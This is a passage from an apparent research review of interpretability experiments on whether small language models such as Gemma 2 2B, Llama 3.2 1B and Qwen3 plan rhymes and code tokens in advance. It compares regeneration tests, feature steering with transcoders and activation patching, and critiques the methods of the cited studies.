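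Length alone isn't a strong objection, because hidden states can be much longer in one model than in another. Jacopin also steered at a fixed layer, about 80% of the way up the network, while Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer and usually found it much lower for the last word. The drop in Llama came from only six lines. Still, the opposite effects are a good reason not to treat differences in steering success between models as differences in planning. They don't affect the regeneration results, which didn't involve steering.

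### Why two tests of the same words can disagree

Qwen3 14B is among the models that passed the regeneration test, but Hanna and Ameisen found that its steered lines set up the new rhyme hardly any better than its original lines did. In both cases, their licensing test kept the first line unchanged and steered the model towards the new rhyme.

Both results may be right, because a small amount of backward planning could show up in one test and not the other. In the regeneration test, the model has only the unfinished line to work from, so even a slight lean towards one rhyme can be detected over thousands of lines. In the licensing test, the model is also steered strongly towards the new sound. When that steering works, it may produce the rhyme after almost any words, but if it fails, perhaps because the researchers missed some relevant features, slightly better words may not be enough to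 produce the rhyme.

How close the adjustment comes to the rhyme may also matter. "Sun and" makes "rain" likely even if the rest of the line would suit any ending. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 retrieves the rhyme a few words before the end of the line, and the two heads in Gemma 2 9B also have most of their effect there. A model could pass the regeneration test by adjusting only the last two or three words, which is much easier than composing a whole line to lead to its ending.

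The regeneration test could also overstate planning, because a vector averaged over 85 lines can encode their subject as well as their rhyme sound. Many common words that rhyme with "night" concern light and darkness, so a vector built from lines ending in those words could make the next line about light. "Light" would then be a likely last word even if the model hadn't planned a rhyme. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing training lines when too many ended in the same word, but that doesn't remove a meaning shared by several words. Hanna and Ameisen steered with features chosen for their sound, which should carry much less of the subject.

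In unsteered couplets, the subject of the first line can have a similar influence, and comparing the original rhyme family with the other nine doesn't correct for it.

Neither group tried the other's combination of steering and test. Running the regeneration test on lines steered only by sound features would help distinguish between the explanations. If those lines still led back to the new rhyme, the licensing test was probably not sensitive enough to detect a weak effect. If they didn't, much of the apparent planning in the steered lines probably came from a change of subject.

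## What happened when the Claude experiment was tried on models under three billion parameters

Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, is among the 23 models that passed Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, so its lines lead towards their rhymes at least slightly more often than chance. Nainani and colleagues had earlier given its instruction-tuned version the same first line about a carrot that Claude had followed with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Claude had also represented "habit" as a candidate rhyme at the newline, but the researchers found no sign that Gemma represented the word before it had to write it.

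### How they searched for a plan

Under their definition, a planning feature must encode a later token, and suppressing the feature early must both remove that token and change the words leading up to it. They check the encoding by applying the model's output step to the feature's vector to see which tokens it makes more likely. A feature passes this check if a token from later in the finished text ranks near the top.

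Claude's "rabbit" features would probably pass both parts of the test, since suppressing them turned "like a starving rabbit" into "a powerful habit".

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation if a feature affects the later token only when the model is about to write it. They don't classify cases where the token already appears in the prompt, because the model may be copying it, or where suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

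Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the researchers had about 16,000 features for each, so a 100-token text has over 40 million combinations of feature and position. For each token the model wrote, they looked for a smaller set, typically 20,000 to 30,000 combinations, that recovered at least 60% of the model's prediction when all the others were switched off. From that set, they selected the features that encoded a later token and suppressed them in groups.

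No group passed the test for any word of the carrot line. The features behind "habit" included some for sounds such as "et" and some for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find this mechanism in Claude. Gemma's wording also fits this mechanism, since "crunchy" suits a carrot but does little to prepare for "habit".

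This result doesn't contradict the regeneration test, because one line can't show that Gemma 2 2B never plans a rhyme, and the method could miss a weak plan spread over many features.

### Planning in short programs

Nainani and colleagues also ran their search on short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. They took 60 exercises that the tuned model solved, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The other 36 received neither label. They found no clear rule for when the model plans.

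In one exercise, the model has to write code that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number, and it begins with `digits.sort()`. Features that promote "sort" are already active on the indentation before "digits". When the researchers suppressed them, the program began with `max_num = 0` instead, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests. This is a good example of backward planning, though only a dot separates "digits" from "sort".

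In another exercise, the model sorts pairs by their second value by writing `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. At "sorted", some active features promote the "1" that comes later. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket after "marks", leaving out the sorting rule. But the features may represent the instruction to sort by the "second value", which Python numbers 1, rather than the coming digit. The model needs that instruction to write the comma after "marks".

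The third published example is harder to accept. The model writes the formula for a tetrahedral number, *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, and Nainani and colleagues trace its plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. That word comes before "the nth tetrahedral number", and the model can attend only to earlier text, so its hidden state at "find" can't contain information about which number it has to compute. Suppressing features there did change the program, but those features can't have been a plan for this formula.

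The untuned version of Gemma solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but the planning exercises may be harder. The untuned model's mistakes are more informative. On the tetrahedral exercise, some of its features promoted the correct "2", but others promoted a minus sign and led it to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the right one. On the exercise with digits, it worked toward "max" and never sorted. The researchers conclude that the model could already plan before tuning, and that tuning improves its choice of plan. Two examples are weak evidence for this. The features also came from an auxiliary model trained on the untuned Gemma, so they may describe the tuned version less well.

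### Three claims in one experiment

Nainani and colleagues looked for plans but didn't repeat Anthropic's most distinctive experiment, which changed the planned word at one position at a time and had an effect only at the newline. Jacopin did so in September 2026 and separated the original result into three claims:

1. The intervention works at a single position.
2. That position is the newline before the line, and not the token next to the rhyme.
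3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation.

Jacopin tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, using six open cross-layer transcoders. A typical prompt is a four-line poem missing its last word. Its third line is "She wandered in the dark about," and its fourth is "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin lowered features for words that rhyme with "about" and raised a feature for "around", at one token at a time, then measured the probability that the next word was "around".

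In Gemma, this probability stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it reached 0.48. The best position was the last token in six of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and the token before it in the seventh. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected word, on Gemma and Llama. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and the effect always peaked at the last token. The pairs reuse a few poems many times, so these are far from 247 independent confirmations, but they give no evidence that the models plan rhymes at the newline.

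Small models therefore support only the first claim, and that support is partly an artefact. Jacopin replaced the "around" feature, and its equivalents in two other combinations, with randomly chosen features. Most of these also had their greatest effect when added at the final token, where each raised the probability of the word it promotes most. A vector added there feeds almost directly into the next prediction, while one added earlier can affect that prediction only through attention.

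The size of the effect distinguished the chosen features from random ones better than the position of its peak did. Random features never raised the word they most promoted above a probability of 0.003, while the chosen features reached 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. In the one Qwen3 combination that Jacopin tested this way, the chosen feature reached only 0.009, about four times the best random one. Random directions also had no comparable effect on the target word. The position of the peak is therefore weak evidence of where a model selects its rhyme.

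### Why the same curve first looked like a replication

In April 2026, Jacopin published a similar sweep on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, presenting it as the first independent replication of Anthropic's finding. The curve had the same shape, flat with one sharp peak. The paper called the position of the peak the "planning site". It acknowledged that this was the last token before the rhyme, whereas Anthropic's was the newline, but treated the difference as a shorter gap between plan and output. However, that gap distinguishes planning from improvisation, and these prompts ended where the rhyme was due, so the models had no words left to plan before it.

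The April paper also reports that 62% to 85% of pairs peaked at the last token. It says this matches Anthropic's figure of about 70%, but that figure measures how often injections succeeded.

A programming error strengthened the impression. The software read the transcoder's features from the wrong point in each layer, so three rhyme features appeared active on the final token. At the correct point, their activity was exactly zero. Jacopin later found the same zero activity in all seven combinations. Suppressing features that are already inactive only pushes the hidden state away from the words they promote and doesn't remove a plan.

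Another result in the April paper fits improvisation better than its author first thought. When Gemma is about to write the rhyme, one attention head in layer 21 puts nearly a third of its attention on "about", the last word of the previous line. The paper describes this head as carrying the plan to the output, but it could equally be fetching the rhyme sound late, as Hanna and Ameisen found in larger Qwen3 models.

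The paper also argued that only transcoders can reveal rhyme planning, because six other methods had failed to make a chosen word the model's first choice. But Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme in both of these models by adding an averaged vector at the last word of the first line. The paper's suggestion that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme is even weaker, because Gemma produced only two rhymes in ten couplets when intact, and none when layers 22 to 25 were skipped.

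### Steering before the line is written

Jacopin cut the poems off at the end of the third line to give the models something to plan, and steered at the newline. The model then wrote the whole fourth line. Four combinations of model and transcoder, with several poems and repeated sampling, produced 8,640 lines.

In Gemma, the injected word opened the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and in none without steering. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which begins with the injected word but still ends with the original rhyme word, "about". In Llama, the injected word came first in 470 of 540 lines. The intervention strongly affected the next token but hardly changed the rhyme several words later.

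Steering Gemma toward "around" had at most a small effect on the rhyme. The number of lines ending in a word that rhymes with "around" rose from 21 to 38, but many of these lines also began with "around", and a line that repeats the injected word can count as a success without any planning. When Jacopin excluded lines in which the word appeared before the end, the count fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it. Jacopin decided to recount after seeing the results, but even the original increase was small compared with Anthropic's experiment, which redirected 70% of Claude's lines.

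Another possible explanation is how Jacopin found the features. Anthropic started from a completed line and traced back to the features that had contributed to it, whereas Jacopin searched each transcoder for features whose vectors promote a rhyming word. Features found this way are likely to be more like Claude's "say" features, which produce a word immediately, than the features that represent a word planned for later. Injecting one at the newline would then push the model to write "around" immediately, which would explain "Around the town".

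Jacopin partly addressed this problem by examining every active feature at the newlines and at ordinary positions within lines, and counting those that promote the coming rhyme. These features were not meaningfully more common at the newlines. In Gemma, none of the active features at the newlines promoted the rhyme, compared with 0.28% at the ordinary positions. However, this check used one poem per combination, and it still identified features by the words they promote, so it would miss a plan in a more abstract form.

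Tools for tracing features back from a completion exist for small models. In a joint review by several research groups, published on Neuronpedia, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe Circuit Tracer, an open library that builds attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B and supports cross-layer transcoders. But Jacopin, who worked on a single consumer graphics card, says that no such tool was available for these transcoders at that scale. Someone with more hardware might be able to run the missing test, although according to the review, the parts of a model that a transcoder fails to capture often block the important paths.

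### How much depends on the transcoder

The open transcoders are also much smaller than Anthropic's, with at most about 2.5 million features compared with 30 million for Claude's. The table shows the injected word's highest probability under each combination in the original sweep.

| Model | Transcoder | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 features | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 features | 0.85 |
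| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 features per layer | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 features per layer | 0.000005 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 features per layer | 0.000002 |

Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder and not the model, but the table doesn't quite establish this. One developer made the transcoders for Gemma and Llama and another made those for Qwen3, so the difference between the first two rows and the rest could come from either the models or the transcoders.

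The two rows for Qwen3 0.6B do compare transcoders on the same model, but the results depended heavily on the choice of feature. With the smaller transcoder, the feature that best represented the whole rhyme group raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while a feature closer to the particular word raised it 33,860-fold. For a different rhyme with the larger transcoder, the broader feature worked better. The best steering strength also varied, from 1 to 25. A researcher who tried only one feature at one strength could have reported almost any result, so a failure to steer a model this way is very weak evidence that the model doesn't plan.

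The rule for ranking features matters just as much. On Llama, an automatic rule initially picked out no useful features in the cross-layer transcoder. After Jacopin corrected the rule, the same transcoder raised the probability of the target word by about 0.9.

### Replacing the whole newline

The final experiment used activation patching, which doesn't require a transcoder, a choice of features or a steering strength. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, replaced the newline's hidden state in one poem with that from the other at every layer, and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

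The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and 4 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemma rhymed with the intended word in only 28% of lines to begin with, so even a perfect transfer would not have produced the new rhyme every time. But the experiment could have detected a change in as few as 1.4% of lines, about a twentieth of that 28%.

The hidden state at the newline did contain some information about the word before it. It differed between the two poems, and after the replacement the new line began with the other poem's final word 33 times, compared with 4 times without it. But Gemma didn't use that information for the rhyme. This is strong evidence against the second claim for this model. It also removes the main doubt about the steering experiments, which was that the features or the transcoders were at fault.

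The number of prompts is still a reason for doubt, because the 1,260 lines came from seven pairings of poems. Only Gemma rhymed often enough on them to be worth testing. Jacopin also doesn't describe a control that replaces the third line's last word, which would have shown that the same software can change a rhyme when it targets the right position.

Ma and Rui ran that comparison on other small models, with five pairs of prompts. In Llama 3 1B, replacing the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in 59% of lines, while replacing the newline changed it in 2%. The figures were 37% and 1% in Gemma 3 1B, and 15% and 2% in Qwen3 1.7B. Neither replacement had much effect in Qwen3 0.6B, with 1% for the last word and 7% for the newline. The two studies used different prompts, but both found that small models don't take their rhyme from the newline.

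The small models could still plan by looking back at the last word of the previous line as they write, and replacing the newline wouldn't interfere with that. Jacopin therefore describes the second and third claims as "not recovered" and avoids saying that small models improvise, a claim made in the first version of the September paper.

Model size may explain the difference from Claude, but no model in these experiments is large enough to test this. Jacopin proposes looking for the smallest model that reproduces Anthropic's full result, including the features at the newline. Gemma 2 would be a sensible family to start with, because Maar and colleagues steered the rhyme from the newline in its 9-billion-parameter version.
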